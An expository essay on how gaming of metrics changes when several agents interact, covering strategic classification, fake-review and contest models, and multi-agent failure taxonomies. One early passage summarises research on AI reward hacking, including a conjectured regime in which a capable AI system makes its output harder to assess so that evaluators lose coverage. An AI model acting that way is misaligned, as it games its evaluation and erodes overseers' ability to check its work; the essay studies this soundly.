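# How the gaming of a metric changes when several different agents interact

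## From one agent and a fixed metric to several agents

A metric is a measured quantity, or a rule built on one, that somebody uses to score, pay or select others. Examples include exam marks, sales figures, search ranks and the tests that programmers run on AI-written code. Each stands in for a goal that is harder to observe, such as what a student has learned or whether the code works. Gaming means raising one's result on the metric in ways that do not serve the goal, as when a student copies homework. An agent is any person, firm or program that chooses how to respond to a metric.

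Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. It is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most accounts involve one measure and one agent responding to it. But the best strategy for one agent often depends on what others do, as when students take exams alongside other students or restaurants share a review site with their rivals. Several agents facing the same metric may enter an arms race, quietly cooperate, or keep changing strategies in response to one another. Occasionally they game the metric less than a lone agent would. To tell which of these effects come from the interaction, we first need to know how a lone agent would behave.

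### One agent and an announced score

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give a clean one. Their model has an evaluator and an agent. The evaluator cannot see what the agent does, only certain features of the result, such as a test score and a homework score, and announces in advance how these will combine into a grade. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, divides it among the available actions, and wants the highest grade. If $x_j$ is the effort spent on action $j$, then feature $i$ takes the value

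$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\, x_j\Big)$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much a unit of action $j$ contributes to feature $i$, and $f_i$ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns.

In their classroom example, a student can spend an hour in three ways. Studying adds 2 to the test and 2 to the homework. Cheating adds 3 to the test and nothing to the homework, while copying answers from the web adds 3 to the homework and nothing to the test. Dishonesty therefore raises the score on either piece of work more than studying does, but the teacher can still make studying the best choice by weighting both in the grade. If we assume constant returns for simplicity and give the test a weight of $w$ and the homework $1-w$, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade, an hour of cheating adds $3w$, and an hour of copying adds $3(1-w)$. Studying is best for any $w$ between one third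 and two thirds. If the teacher puts all the weight on the test, the student cheats.

Adjusting the weights does not always work. Suppose cheating and copying each add 5 an hour instead of 3. Whatever the weights, one of the two is now worth at least 2.5, and studying is still worth 2. This happens because the student can make a favourable swap, replacing an hour of studying with two fifths of an hour of cheating and two fifths of copying, which gives exactly the same scores and leaves a fifth of an hour over. A monotone scoring rule (one under which better features never lower the grade, and some improvement always raises it) can get the student to study if and only if no such swap exists. Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem is that whenever any monotone rule can bring about a given division of effort, a linear rule, which is a weighted sum of the features, can too. The size of the budget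 and the shape of the $f_i$ affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

The theorem assumes a single agent, or a group of identical ones, that optimises perfectly, and an evaluator who knows the agent's options in detail. Kleinberg and Raghavan left groups of differing agents open, but the classroom example shows that such differences matter. Suppose one student is better at cheating on tests (5 an hour, with copying still at 3) and another is better at copying (5 an hour, with cheating at 3). The first studies only if $w$ lies between 1/3 and 2/5, and the second only if it lies between 3/5 and 2/3. These ranges don't overlap, so the teacher can get either student to study, but no single pair of weights gets both to do so. Researchers later studied this problem in models of many applicants. Keeping the rule secret does little to solve the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that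 people can infer a hidden rule from the decisions it produces, and that hiding it favours insiders who already know how the system works.

The two students in this example share a rule but don't affect each other, so differences between agents can make a metric fail even when the agents don't interact.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a more recent version of the single-agent baseline, with an AI system in place of the student. The evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, and the system shifts effort from the qualities that aren't checked to those that are. The paper calls this the Goodhart regime, and better evaluation helps there. The paper also conjectures, but does not prove, that there is a second regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, in which a capable system spends part of its effort on making its output harder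 to assess. The evaluator may then lose coverage faster than it can add any. A single agent may therefore be enough to make a metric less reliable over time, so such a decline is not by itself evidence that several agents are interacting.

### What other agents add

AI researchers usually describe a single agent acting over time with a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent's behavior doesn't change the rules that determine the next state of the world and the reward. A benchmark fits this description well because its questions stay the same however good a system becomes at answering them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the description fails once other agents watch and adapt. The right model is then a Markov game, in which the same action has different consequences as the other players change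 what they do. They also argue that the harder a system exploits a past regularity, the faster others adapt and eliminate it. The move to Markov games is standard theory, but the claim about faster adaptation comes from a position paper, whose opening scene of rival booking systems filling San Francisco's restaurants with phantom reservations one evening in 2027 is invented.

Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a restaurant that pays people to write good reviews. Suppose it has a rival that cooks equally well, and a review site sends the two of them customers worth 10 in total. If their ratings are equal, each gets 5. If only one buys fake reviews, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Fake reviews cost the buyer 2. The table shows what each restaurant has left after paying for any fake reviews, with the first restaurant's figure first.

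| | Second buys no fakes | Second buys fakes |
|---|---|---|
| First buys no fakes | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| First buys fakes | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the action that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. The first restaurant does better by buying whether the second stays honest (6 against 5) or buys too (3 against 2), and the same is true for the second. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each agent's action is a best response to the others' actions. The only one here has both restaurants buying and earning 3 each, although they would earn 5 each if neither bought. They end up worse off because of an externality, which is an effect of one agent's action on another agent's costs or rewards. Here, each restaurant's purchase reduces the other's earnings by 3.

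The rivalry causes all of the gaming in this example. In the single-agent baseline, a restaurant with no rival on the site would get all 10 with or without the fakes, so it would have no reason to spend 2 on them.

So far the site has done nothing, but it could commit to a rule first and let the restaurants respond, which would make this a Stackelberg game. Fake reviews cost a restaurant 2 and bring in 3 extra whatever the other restaurant does, so both restaurants will stop if the site commits to checks that cost a restaurant that buys them more than 1 on average. The teacher who announces a grading scheme also commits first, but has to anticipate only one student rather than two restaurants that are also watching each other.

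If the second restaurant instead has no contacts in the fake-review trade and would have to pay 4 for fake reviews, it stays honest whatever the first one does. The first still buys them, and the two end with 6 and 2 respectively. There are half as many fake reviews as when both cheated, but the ratings are now wrong. When both cheated, the fakes cancelled out and the two equally good restaurants had equal ratings, whereas now the first is rated higher. A difference between agents can therefore reduce the amount of gaming while increasing the damage to the metric.

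### Five ways for several agents to fail

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) is the most direct attempt to extend Goodhart's law to many agents. Manheim defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances harms its own outcome through its behaviour, because of what one or more other agents do. The failure need not involve malice or a breakdown of the whole system. The two restaurants that end up with 3 instead of 5 arguably fit this definition. It excludes a cartel whose members profit from raising prices, so it covers only part of what several agents can do to a metric.

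Manheim sorts such failures into five kinds:

- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate, and a familiar single-agent failure follows.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals clash anyway, as when research groups spend on chasing grants what they could have spent on research.
- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent with a good model of its victim picks the situations the victim handles worst, as a chess engine might pick openings.
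- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence from it.
- Goal co-option: an opponent who controls the system the victim runs on, or relies on, alters the victim's rewards, data or outputs.

Some of the categories differ only slightly. Making real trades to lure others into a price movement counts as adversarial optimisation, while posting orders and quickly cancelling them for the same purpose counts as spoofing. In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim wrote that he meant the list to be exhaustive and free of overlap but was not sure that it was either. The published paper calls the list conceptually complete, though it acknowledges that the examples leave out agents who manipulate others indirectly or who coordinate to manipulate the system, and that more specific kinds of failure may matter when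 more agents are involved.

Accidental steering is the kind that depends most on the number of agents. In Manheim's model, the metric matches the goal up to a threshold, beyond which the goal falls as the metric rises. No agent can reach the threshold alone, but several together can. If the threshold is 10 and each agent raises the metric by 4, one agent brings both the metric and the goal to 4, and two bring both to 8. A third raises the metric to 12, but the goal falls to −2, because under Manheim's formula it equals 10 minus the metric beyond the threshold. A tester who tried any one or two of the three agents would have found nothing wrong.

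Whether agents cross the threshold depends on the sum of their pushes, not on the number of agents. Two agents that push by 7 and 4 cross it together, while three that push by 4, 4 and 1 stay below it. A single strong agent could also reach the break at the threshold. Manheim's draft illustrates this break with height, which correlates with basketball ability across the ordinary range but not at the extreme. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. With several agents, the total can reach an extreme without any one agent going that far.

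In a second version of the model, each agent adjusts its own variable and cannot see the others', so even agents who share a goal have no obvious way to tell how close the total is to the threshold. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in separate regions, each watching its local stock while the combined catch passes the point at which the population collapses. He also cites two simple pricing bots that drove the price of a biology book on Amazon into the millions.

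A commenter on Manheim's post *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models* suspected that most of these failures were not new. The commenter said that overfishing would happen even if everyone knew exactly what it would do. Coordination failure looked like a large prisoner's dilemma, the game the two restaurants are playing. Adversarial optimisation looked like a special case of the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another whose interests differ and whose actions it cannot fully observe. The commenter took spoofing and co-option to be special cases of adversarial optimisation, with related problems in computer security. Only accidental steering was unfamiliar to the commenter, who still would not have been surprised to learn of earlier work on it.

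In the post, Manheim argues that game theory "cheated" by assuming that agents are perfect Bayesians, who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and that they know one another's objectives. Real agents' models of the world are too small for either. A theorist can allow for uncertainty about objectives, but must then choose a set of possible objectives and assign them probabilities, and the set may omit the true objective. In his reply to the comment, Manheim conceded that related work exists in economics, public policy, law, biology and several other fields, but doubted that tracing every connection would help applied work on AI much. He also concedes in his paper that game-theoretic notation can express the failures, though it makes the specifications more complicated.

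The commenter seems right about most of the list. Rivals who buy reviews or set prices usually have a fair idea of what the others want, and ordinary game theory handles them well. Manheim's reply is strongest for accidental steering, where an agent may not know that anyone else is pushing. Machine learning researchers have since become more interested in the older theory. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economists' model of delegation applies when a supervising AI agent hands subtasks to specialised agents that know things it does not, and that earlier researchers could ignore this because they assumed that all the agents shared one objective. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found the textbook versions of that model too narrow even for their one student, because those versions typically reward a single action based on a single observed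 outcome.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, found Manheim's approach helpful but too narrow to capture every source of risk. They sort failures by whether the agents share objectives and whether cooperation among them is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act together. Conflict, used more broadly than in everyday speech, covers any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for instance among sellers in a market.

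Three agents that share a goal and overshoot the threshold of 10 have miscoordinated, while the two restaurants that buy fake reviews are in conflict. The review site would welcome an agreement between the restaurants to stop buying fake reviews, but an agreement between them on the price of a main course would be collusion. An agreement among agents can therefore be a remedy or a failure, depending on what the metric or the market is for, and the agents' own profits don't determine which it is.

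Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment in which agents failed to coordinate purely because they differed from each other. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, where cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. The two models then had to clear a path in simulated scenes. They failed in 2 of 40 runs without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. Forty runs is a small sample, and training two models on incompatible rules nearly guarantees this result. Still, each model followed its own convention correctly, so testing either one alone against that convention would have missed the problem.

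They expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as the systems become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals. The foundation still uses the same three categories. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) uses them to argue that each way of training agents together has its own hazards, and that a developer who guards only against collusion will miss the others.

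None of the three categories is defined in terms of a metric, however. The two drivers miscoordinated without gaming anything, and the student who cheats on the test is the only agent in the model. To find out how interaction changes gaming, one has to compare the same metric with and without the other agents. Adding a rival restaurant, for example, turned fake reviews from a waste of money into the best response. It also matters whether the agents differ in cost, ability, aims, information or speed. Making fakes more expensive for one restaurant halved the cheating and spoiled the ratings. The quality of the evidence matters too. A theorem holds for agents that optimise in the way it assumes, and an experimental result holds for the systems and tasks tested. Records from real markets and contests show what agents actually did, but they seldom include a lone agent for comparison.

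## Students and applicants facing a published scoring rule

Children who grow up in homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will do well. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the school counts them can buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a problem that now has its own literature. A school, lender or employer publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects applicants. Applicants then spend money or effort to change their features so that they are accepted.

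### Many applicants with one problem each

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the school publishes a rule $f$ that gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with true features $x$ can present other features $y$ at a cost of $c(x,y)$, and chooses $y$ to maximise

$$f(y) - c(x,y)$$

Being accepted rather than rejected adds 2 to an applicant's utility, while changing their features reduces it. An applicant who would otherwise fail therefore considers the passing change that reduces utility least, making it if the reduction is less than 2 and changing nothing if it is more. The school wants to accept the applicants whose true features merit it. It sets its rule first and has to anticipate how applicants will respond, so this is a Stackelberg game.

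Suppose that the deserving families are those with more than 50 books, and that each extra book costs 0.04. No family will then buy 50 books or more. If the school requires 51, a family with only 2 can buy enough to get in. If it requires 100, every family that started with more than 50 can reach the threshold and no other family finds it worthwhile. The school then accepts exactly the deserving families, but many of them have had to buy books they didn't want.

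This works because the cost is simply the price of the shelf a family shows minus the price of the shelf it already had. Hardt and colleagues call costs of this form separable, and they give an efficient algorithm for them that learns from past examples and gets as close as the school likes to the best achievable accuracy. For costs in general, they show that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a more modest aim, finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve, is also computationally hard.

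None of this depends on how many families apply. What a family should buy depends only on the books it already has, the price of books and the published rule. With a thousand applicants, the model is the single-agent baseline repeated a thousand times, and the school adds up the results. Applicants who are unsure of the rule also decide independently. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, find that such applicants favour features that they expect to count for more and whose weight they are surer of, which may not be the features the school hoped they would work on.

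### One grading rule for different students

Even without any interaction between the two students in the classroom example, no weighting of the test and homework marks could get both to study, because one was better at cheating on tests and the other at copying homework. The teacher can get both to study by giving each student the lower of the two marks. An hour of studying then earns a grade of 2. Without studying, the student who is better at cheating on tests can earn at most 1.875, by cheating for three eighths of the hour and copying for the rest, which makes the two marks equal. The same is true of the other student with cheating and copying swapped, so both study.

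Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that with one kind of student, a weighted sum works whenever any monotone rule does. This is not true when students differ. In *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020) construct classes of any size in which a weighted sum can get only one student to do the right work, while a nonlinear rule gets all of them to do it.

Sometimes no scoring rule can keep every student from cheating. In a version of their example, an hour of studying gives Ann 4 on the test and 1 on the homework, and gives Ben 1 on the test and 4 on the homework. An hour of cheating gives Ann 9 on the homework and Ben 9 on the test. If the teacher had only one of these students, she could prevent cheating by grading Ann only on the test or Ben only on the homework. But if Ann studies for half an hour and cheats for the other half, she gets 2 on the test and 5 on the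 homework, which beats Ben's honest marks on both. Any rule that rewards better marks must therefore give Ann a higher grade for honest study than it gives Ben, or she will cheat. By the same reasoning, it must give Ben a higher grade than Ann, which is impossible.

The general theorem is similar. Suppose we choose an honest behaviour for each student, then draw an arrow from one student to another whenever the first can dishonestly match the second's honest marks. A monotone rule can keep everyone honest if and only if, for some choice of honest behaviours, no loop of arrows contains a student who can dishonestly exceed the next student's honest marks.

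How hard it is to find a good rule depends on what the teacher wants. If all the students must behave and the grade has a fixed number of components, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a rule or show that none exists. If the teacher accepts that some students will cheat and wants as many as possible to stay honest, the problem is NP-complete for monotone rules, even with a fixed number of components. Restricting the teacher to weighted sums makes the problem tractable again but rules out the rules that work best for mixed classes.

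### Who pays when gaming is cheaper for some

Now suppose that families in group A can get books for 0.02 each, while families in group B still pay 0.04. If the school requires 100 books, any group A family that owns even one can afford to buy the rest. Requiring 150 keeps out the undeserving group A families, but deserving group B families with between 51 and 100 books can then no longer afford enough to get in. Any requirement between 100 and 150 admits some undeserving group A families and shuts out some deserving group B families.

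Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that, in general, a school that picks its rule sensibly will wrongly accept only members of the group with lower costs and wrongly reject only members of the group with higher costs. This happens even if the school knows both groups' costs exactly, as long as it has to apply one rule to everybody. The school therefore loses the near-perfect accuracy that Hardt and colleagues achieved, even with separable costs.

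Accuracy also doesn't measure what deserving applicants spend. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this as the social burden, the average minimum that deserving applicants must spend to be admitted. When the school requires 51 books, deserving families spend nothing. When it requires 100, a group B family with 60 books spends 1.6. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, a school must increase this burden to become more accurate than it would be with its original rule, the one suited to applicants who never game. If the two groups' deserving members have the same features but changes cost group B $\kappa$ times as much, the difference in burden is $\kappa - 1$ times group A's burden, so every step the school takes against gaming widens the gap. For this reason, they recommend that institutions consider a threshold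 between the original rule and the most accurate one.

Hu and colleagues show that helping group B with its costs, an obvious remedy, can leave every applicant worse off or no better off. In one of their examples, each applicant has a single score between 0 and 1, and acceptance is worth 1. Members of group A deserve acceptance if their true score is at least 0.4. The threshold for group B is 0.3, because the score understates how good its members are. The school may pay a share of group B's costs if this improves its decisions enough to be worth the money. The last row of the table follows from the example's cost function.

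| | No subsidy | School pays 44% of group B's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Score the school asks for | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Group A members wrongly accepted | True scores from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Group B members wrongly rejected | None | True scores from 0.3 to 0.348 |
| Cost to a group B member with a true score of 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

Without the subsidy, raising the threshold to keep out group A would also exclude deserving members of group B. With the subsidy, most of group B can meet a higher threshold, so the school raises it by enough to more than cancel out the help. If the school had kept the threshold at 0.398, the same subsidy would have cut group B's costs and let in its members with true scores of about 0.23 or higher. That would have helped group B but made the school's decisions less accurate.

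Hu and colleagues prove only that such cases exist. They find others with different cost functions, and with a school that weights wrongful rejections twice as heavily as wrongful acceptances. But they also point out that a school can avoid the problem by committing not to raise its standard. In the example, applicants do not affect one another directly. The payment to group B harms group A only through the school's choice of threshold, so a researcher who tested applicants against a fixed rule would miss the harm.

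Well-meant help has also widened a gap in practice, although the mechanism was different. Many universities let academics stop the tenure clock for a year after having a child, regardless of gender. Milli and colleagues cite research which found that these policies increased the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure. The suggested explanation is that men got more research done during the extra year because women did more of the childcare.

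All these models take the costs of gaming as given, but a school's admission criteria can change those costs for later applicants. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a school that must choose its criteria before it knows how large this effect will be.

### When applicants affect one another's costs

If one family fills its attic with books, the price of books barely moves. If every family does, books are no longer cheap. Similarly, a university may not notice a few applicants who falsely say they were top of their class, but may start checking if dozens from the same school do. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, add effects of this kind to the model. An applicant $i$ with true features $x_i$ who reports $r_i$ gets

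$$u_i = g_i\,f_\omega(r_i) - c(x_i, r_i) - \sum_{j \neq i} t(x_i, r_i, x_j, r_j)$$

Here $f_\omega(r_i)$ is the score that the published rule, with weights $\omega$, gives to the report, and $g_i$ is how much this applicant gains from a higher score. The second term is the applicant's cost. The last term, which is new, adds up the harm that the other applicants do to this one. Without it, each applicant's best report would be the same whatever the others did. Adding it creates a game among the applicants, and the school has to predict its Nash equilibrium.

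A small example shows what changes. Suppose that manipulating by an amount $x$ gains an applicant $x$ and costs $x^2$. Alone, the applicant maximises $x - x^2$, manipulates by 0.5 and ends up with 0.25. Now add an identical rival, and let each of them suffer an externality of 0.25 times the square of their combined manipulation. The first applicant gets

$$x_1 - x_1^2 - 0.25\,(x_1+x_2)^2$$

and does best by choosing $x_1 = 0.4 - 0.2\,x_2$. The more the rival manipulates, the less the first applicant does. If both follow this formula, each manipulates by 1/3, which is less than either would alone. The total, however, rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Whether interaction has reduced gaming depends on whether the school cares about how distorted each file is or how much distortion there is overall.

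The applicants still manipulate more than is good for them. When each manipulates by 1/3, each gets about 0.111. If they could agree to manipulate by only 1/4 each, both would get 0.125. Neither will stick to that agreement without enforcement, because each ignores the harm done to the other.

If the rival's cost function for manipulation is $2x^2$ instead of $x^2$, the rival manipulates by about 0.18, and the first applicant increases from 0.33 to 0.36. Making gaming harder for one applicant leads the other to do more of it, though the total still falls.

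To find the equilibrium in general, Hossain and colleagues use a potential function. This is a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as an applicant's own payoff whenever that applicant alone changes a report. In the example it is

$$\Phi = x_1 + x_2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - 0.25\,(x_1+x_2)^2$$

If only the first applicant moves, the terms of $\Phi$ that contain just $x_2$ stay the same, and the remaining terms are the first applicant's payoff. An equilibrium is therefore a point where neither applicant can raise $\Phi$ alone. Since $\Phi$ is shaped like a single smooth hill, there is only one such point, and applicants who take turns responding to each other will climb to it. Starting from 0.5, the responses are 0.3, 0.34, 0.332 and so on, approaching 1/3. The top of the hill is not the best outcome for the applicants, because $\Phi$ counts the externality once although both of them suffer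 it.

Three assumptions guarantee this result. The cost of a manipulation is proportional to the square of its size. Externalities are symmetric, so any two applicants harm each other equally. The total externality an applicant suffers is a smooth, convex function of everyone's manipulations, which roughly means that additional manipulation does more and more harm. Symmetry is enough for a potential function to exist, and the other two assumptions give it a single peak. Hossain and colleagues show that a weaker condition can replace those two, but they still need symmetry.

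The assumption that applicants harm each other equally seems the hardest to defend when applicants differ. A wealthy family that hires the best admissions consultant may harm a poor family more than the poor family could harm it. The form of the externality also determines who suffers. In the example, honest applicants lose out when others manipulate, as they would if lenders responded to inflated credit scores by becoming stricter with everybody. In another version, the harm depends on the product of the two applicants' manipulations, so an honest applicant is not harmed.

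The school can learn a good rule because the equilibrium is unique. Hossain and colleagues prove that small changes in the weights move the equilibrium only slightly, and from this they derive a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee. Given enough past rounds of applications, the linear rule that does best on those rounds will very probably do nearly as well on new ones as the best possible linear rule, even though the number of applicants varies. The school needs more data if there are more features or if the equilibrium is more sensitive to the weights. It also needs to know the applicants' costs and externalities. Finding the best rule on the past data is still a hard optimisation problem, but the paper shows how to search for it by gradual adjustment.

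In simulations on artificial data, a rule trained to account for the equilibrium did better than one whose training ignored externalities. Hossain and colleagues think a school that ignores externalities probably prepares for more extreme manipulation than it will see. In the small example, it would expect manipulation of 0.5 and see 0.33.

### When places are limited

So far, admitting one applicant has never taken a place from another. The school in the books example would admit every family with 100 books, however many there were. Real schools and employers usually have a fixed number of places, and *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) builds its model around this limit. In the model, an applicant's score is a skill component multiplied by an effort component. The school ranks applicants by score and gives each rank some probability of admission.

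Every applicant ends up in the same admission band as if nobody had made an effort. If reaching a certain score is worth the effort for one applicant, reaching at least that score is worth it for every more skilled applicant, because they need less effort to do so. Competition does determine how much effort applicants make. Each admitted applicant has to do just enough that those below the cutoff would not gain by overtaking them. Liu and colleagues compare this to the price in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid.

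With the functions from Liu and colleagues' illustrations and places for 20% of applicants, the weakest applicant admitted puts in effort equal to the full value of the place. The strongest puts in 41% of that value, and the average is 65%. An applicant with no rivals would have got the place without any effort. Rivals' effort forces applicants to make more of their own, whereas in the example with externalities, a rival's gaming made gaming less attractive.

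Whether this is gaming depends on what applicants do to raise their scores. Liu and colleagues assume that the school wants higher scores, as it might if applicants were learning mathematics. If they are memorising tricks for the test, their effort is wasted.

A school can reduce applicants' effort by adding chance. If the top 40% in the same example enter a lottery in which each has an even chance of a place, total effort, measured against the value of the places, falls from 65% to 39%. Liu and colleagues prove that applicants as a whole are never worse off with more randomness of this kind, and are best off with a pure lottery. A school that cares only about the scores of those it admits prefers no lottery if the only alternative is a single band of applicants with equal chances. With more bands, a school may get higher scores from a lottery when a few applicants are far more skilled than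 the rest, by giving middling applicants some chance and the top ones a better chance.

Now suppose that applicants in group A come from better schools and get 25% more from the same skill and effort than those in group B. The groups are the same size and have the same distribution of skill. A strict cutoff admits 29% of group A and 11% of group B, while the lottery for the top 40% admits 23% and 17%. Among applicants of equal skill who qualify in both groups, those from group B also have to work harder for the same chance of admission. Competition doesn't correct the score's bias towards group A, because everyone competes on that biased score. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that when applicants respond strategically, any fixed threshold violates the principle that similar people should get similar treatment.

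Liu and colleagues treat the applicants as a continuum, in which no individual affects the overall ranking. This is reasonable for a large university but less so for five people who want the same job. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) also studies a contest between two groups. It notes that exact equilibria are hard to describe for a limited number of candidates, and uses approximate ones for large populations.

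### Tests on real data

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) observed that most research in the field had been theoretical, and tests since then have come little closer to studying real applicants. Hardt and colleagues used real spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and found that their method beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and a partly wrong model of what spammers lose by changing their reviews. But they had to make up those losses, for instance by assuming that removing a link to malware hurts a spammer.

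Milli and colleagues used 301,536 real American credit scores. Among people who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so the disadvantage in features is real. Raising the lending threshold increased the difference in burden between the two groups, but they calculated this from an assumption about how hard it is to gain each extra point, without observing anyone trying to raise a score. Efthymiou and colleagues based their simulations on a medical study of heart disease risk, and they also modeled people's responses to the rule.

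*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares the theory's predictions with advice from language models. In one task, a model recommends how much effort a law school applicant should put into raising a grade average and an admission test score. The theory can at least fail this test, because the responses don't come from its own equations. But the prompt defines the cost of effort as half its square and the reward as the increase in the chance of admission. Real applicants have to work out their own costs and may get them wrong.

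The evidence is thinnest for interaction between applicants. Liu and colleagues offer theorems and numerical illustrations. Hossain and colleagues tested their model only on artificial data, and they write that someone still needs to measure real costs and externalities, with the help of the people involved.

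## Employees and athletes competing for a prize

Economists have better evidence on how employees and athletes compete than on how applicants do, because they can run contests in a laboratory and because sports leave detailed records. The reward in a contest depends on a contestant's standing against the others, as with a promotion, a bonus for the top seller or a place on a leaderboard of AI models. Contestants can therefore win by raising their own result or by lowering somebody else's, which would be pointless for anyone working alone.

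### Paying by rank

Lazear and Rosen set out the standard model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). A worker's output is $q = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the effort or skill the worker chooses to put in and $\varepsilon$ is luck. Effort costs the worker $C(\mu)$, and each further unit costs more than the last. The single-agent baseline is a piece rate. If the firm pays the worker the full value of each unit of output, the worker adds effort until another unit would cost more than that value.

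Now suppose that two identical workers compete. The one with the higher output gets $W_1$ and the other gets $W_2$. Effort now pays only through the chance of winning, and in equilibrium both workers choose the $\mu$ at which

$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

Here $C'(\mu)$ is the cost of one more unit of effort, and $g(0)$ is how much that unit adds to the chance of winning when the two are level. Effort depends on the gap between the prizes, so raising both equally affects whether people want to enter but not how hard they work. More luck makes $g(0)$ smaller, so the gap has to be wider to produce the same effort. With the right gap, the firm gets the same effort as it would with a piece rate. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, although the person's skills do not triple that day. The president's salary is a prize that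 motivates people in more junior positions.

A prize for beating a fixed target can produce the same effort as a prize for beating a colleague, so in this model ranking people doesn't by itself make them work harder or game the metric more. The advantage of ranking is that it may cost less to see who did better than to measure what each person did, and a comparison removes luck that affects everyone equally. Suppose a salesperson's figures vary with personal luck, with a variance of 1, and with the state of the economy, with a variance of 4. Pay based on the figures then reflects noise with a variance of 5. In a comparison of two salespeople, the economy cancels out and only their personal luck remains, with a variance of 2. If the economy's variance were 0.5, the comparison would be noisier, with a variance of 2 rather than 1.5. A comparison also removes the effect of a supervisor who marks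 everybody too harshly. If both salespeople pad their figures equally, the padding cancels out too, as the two restaurants' fake reviews did, but the firm can no longer tell how much it sold.

### When one contestant has lower costs

The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, makes it easy to see what differences between contestants do. Each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If the prize is worth $V$ and a unit of effort costs the first contestant $c_1$, that contestant's expected payoff is

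$$V\,\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2} - c_1x_1$$

A little more effort raises the first contestant's chance of winning at a rate of $x_2/(x_1+x_2)^2$. It is worth adding until the gain equals the cost, and the same goes for the second contestant, so in equilibrium

$$\frac{V x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = c_1, \qquad \frac{V x_1}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = c_2$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $c_1x_1 = c_2x_2$. The two contestants spend the same amount, and the one with lower costs gets more effort for it. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, show that equal spending also holds in equilibrium when the contestants compete on several tasks at once. Adding the two equations shows that total effort is $V/(c_1+c_2)$, and therefore

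$$x_1 = \frac{V c_2}{(c_1+c_2)^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{V c_1}{(c_1+c_2)^2}$$

The table works this out for a prize worth 100.

| Unit costs | Effort of each | Total effort | Total spending | First contestant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 37.5 and 12.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 1 and 3 | 18.75 and 6.25 | 25 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 44.4 and 22.2 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 67% |

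If the effort is useful work, an employer has little reason to object to the second row. The total is the same as in the first row, the effort is less of a burden on the workers, and the more efficient worker usually wins. If the effort is gaming, the contestants in the first row waste effort worth half the prize and have the same chances of winning as if neither had gamed. In the second row they waste less, but the contestant who finds gaming easier wins three times out of four, even if both are equally deserving. The total amount of gaming is 50 in both rows, so anyone who monitored only the total would miss this change.

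In the third row, gaming becomes harder for the second contestant only, and both do less of it. The first can ease off because the rival is easier to beat. By contrast, when manipulation became harder for one of the two applicants who harmed each other by manipulating, the other manipulated more. So to predict the effect of a crackdown on one contestant, an organiser needs to know how the contestants affect each other, as well as how hard gaming is for that contestant. In the last row, one contestant finds an easier way to game. This slightly discourages the other, whose gaming falls from 25 to 22.2, but total gaming rises by a third.

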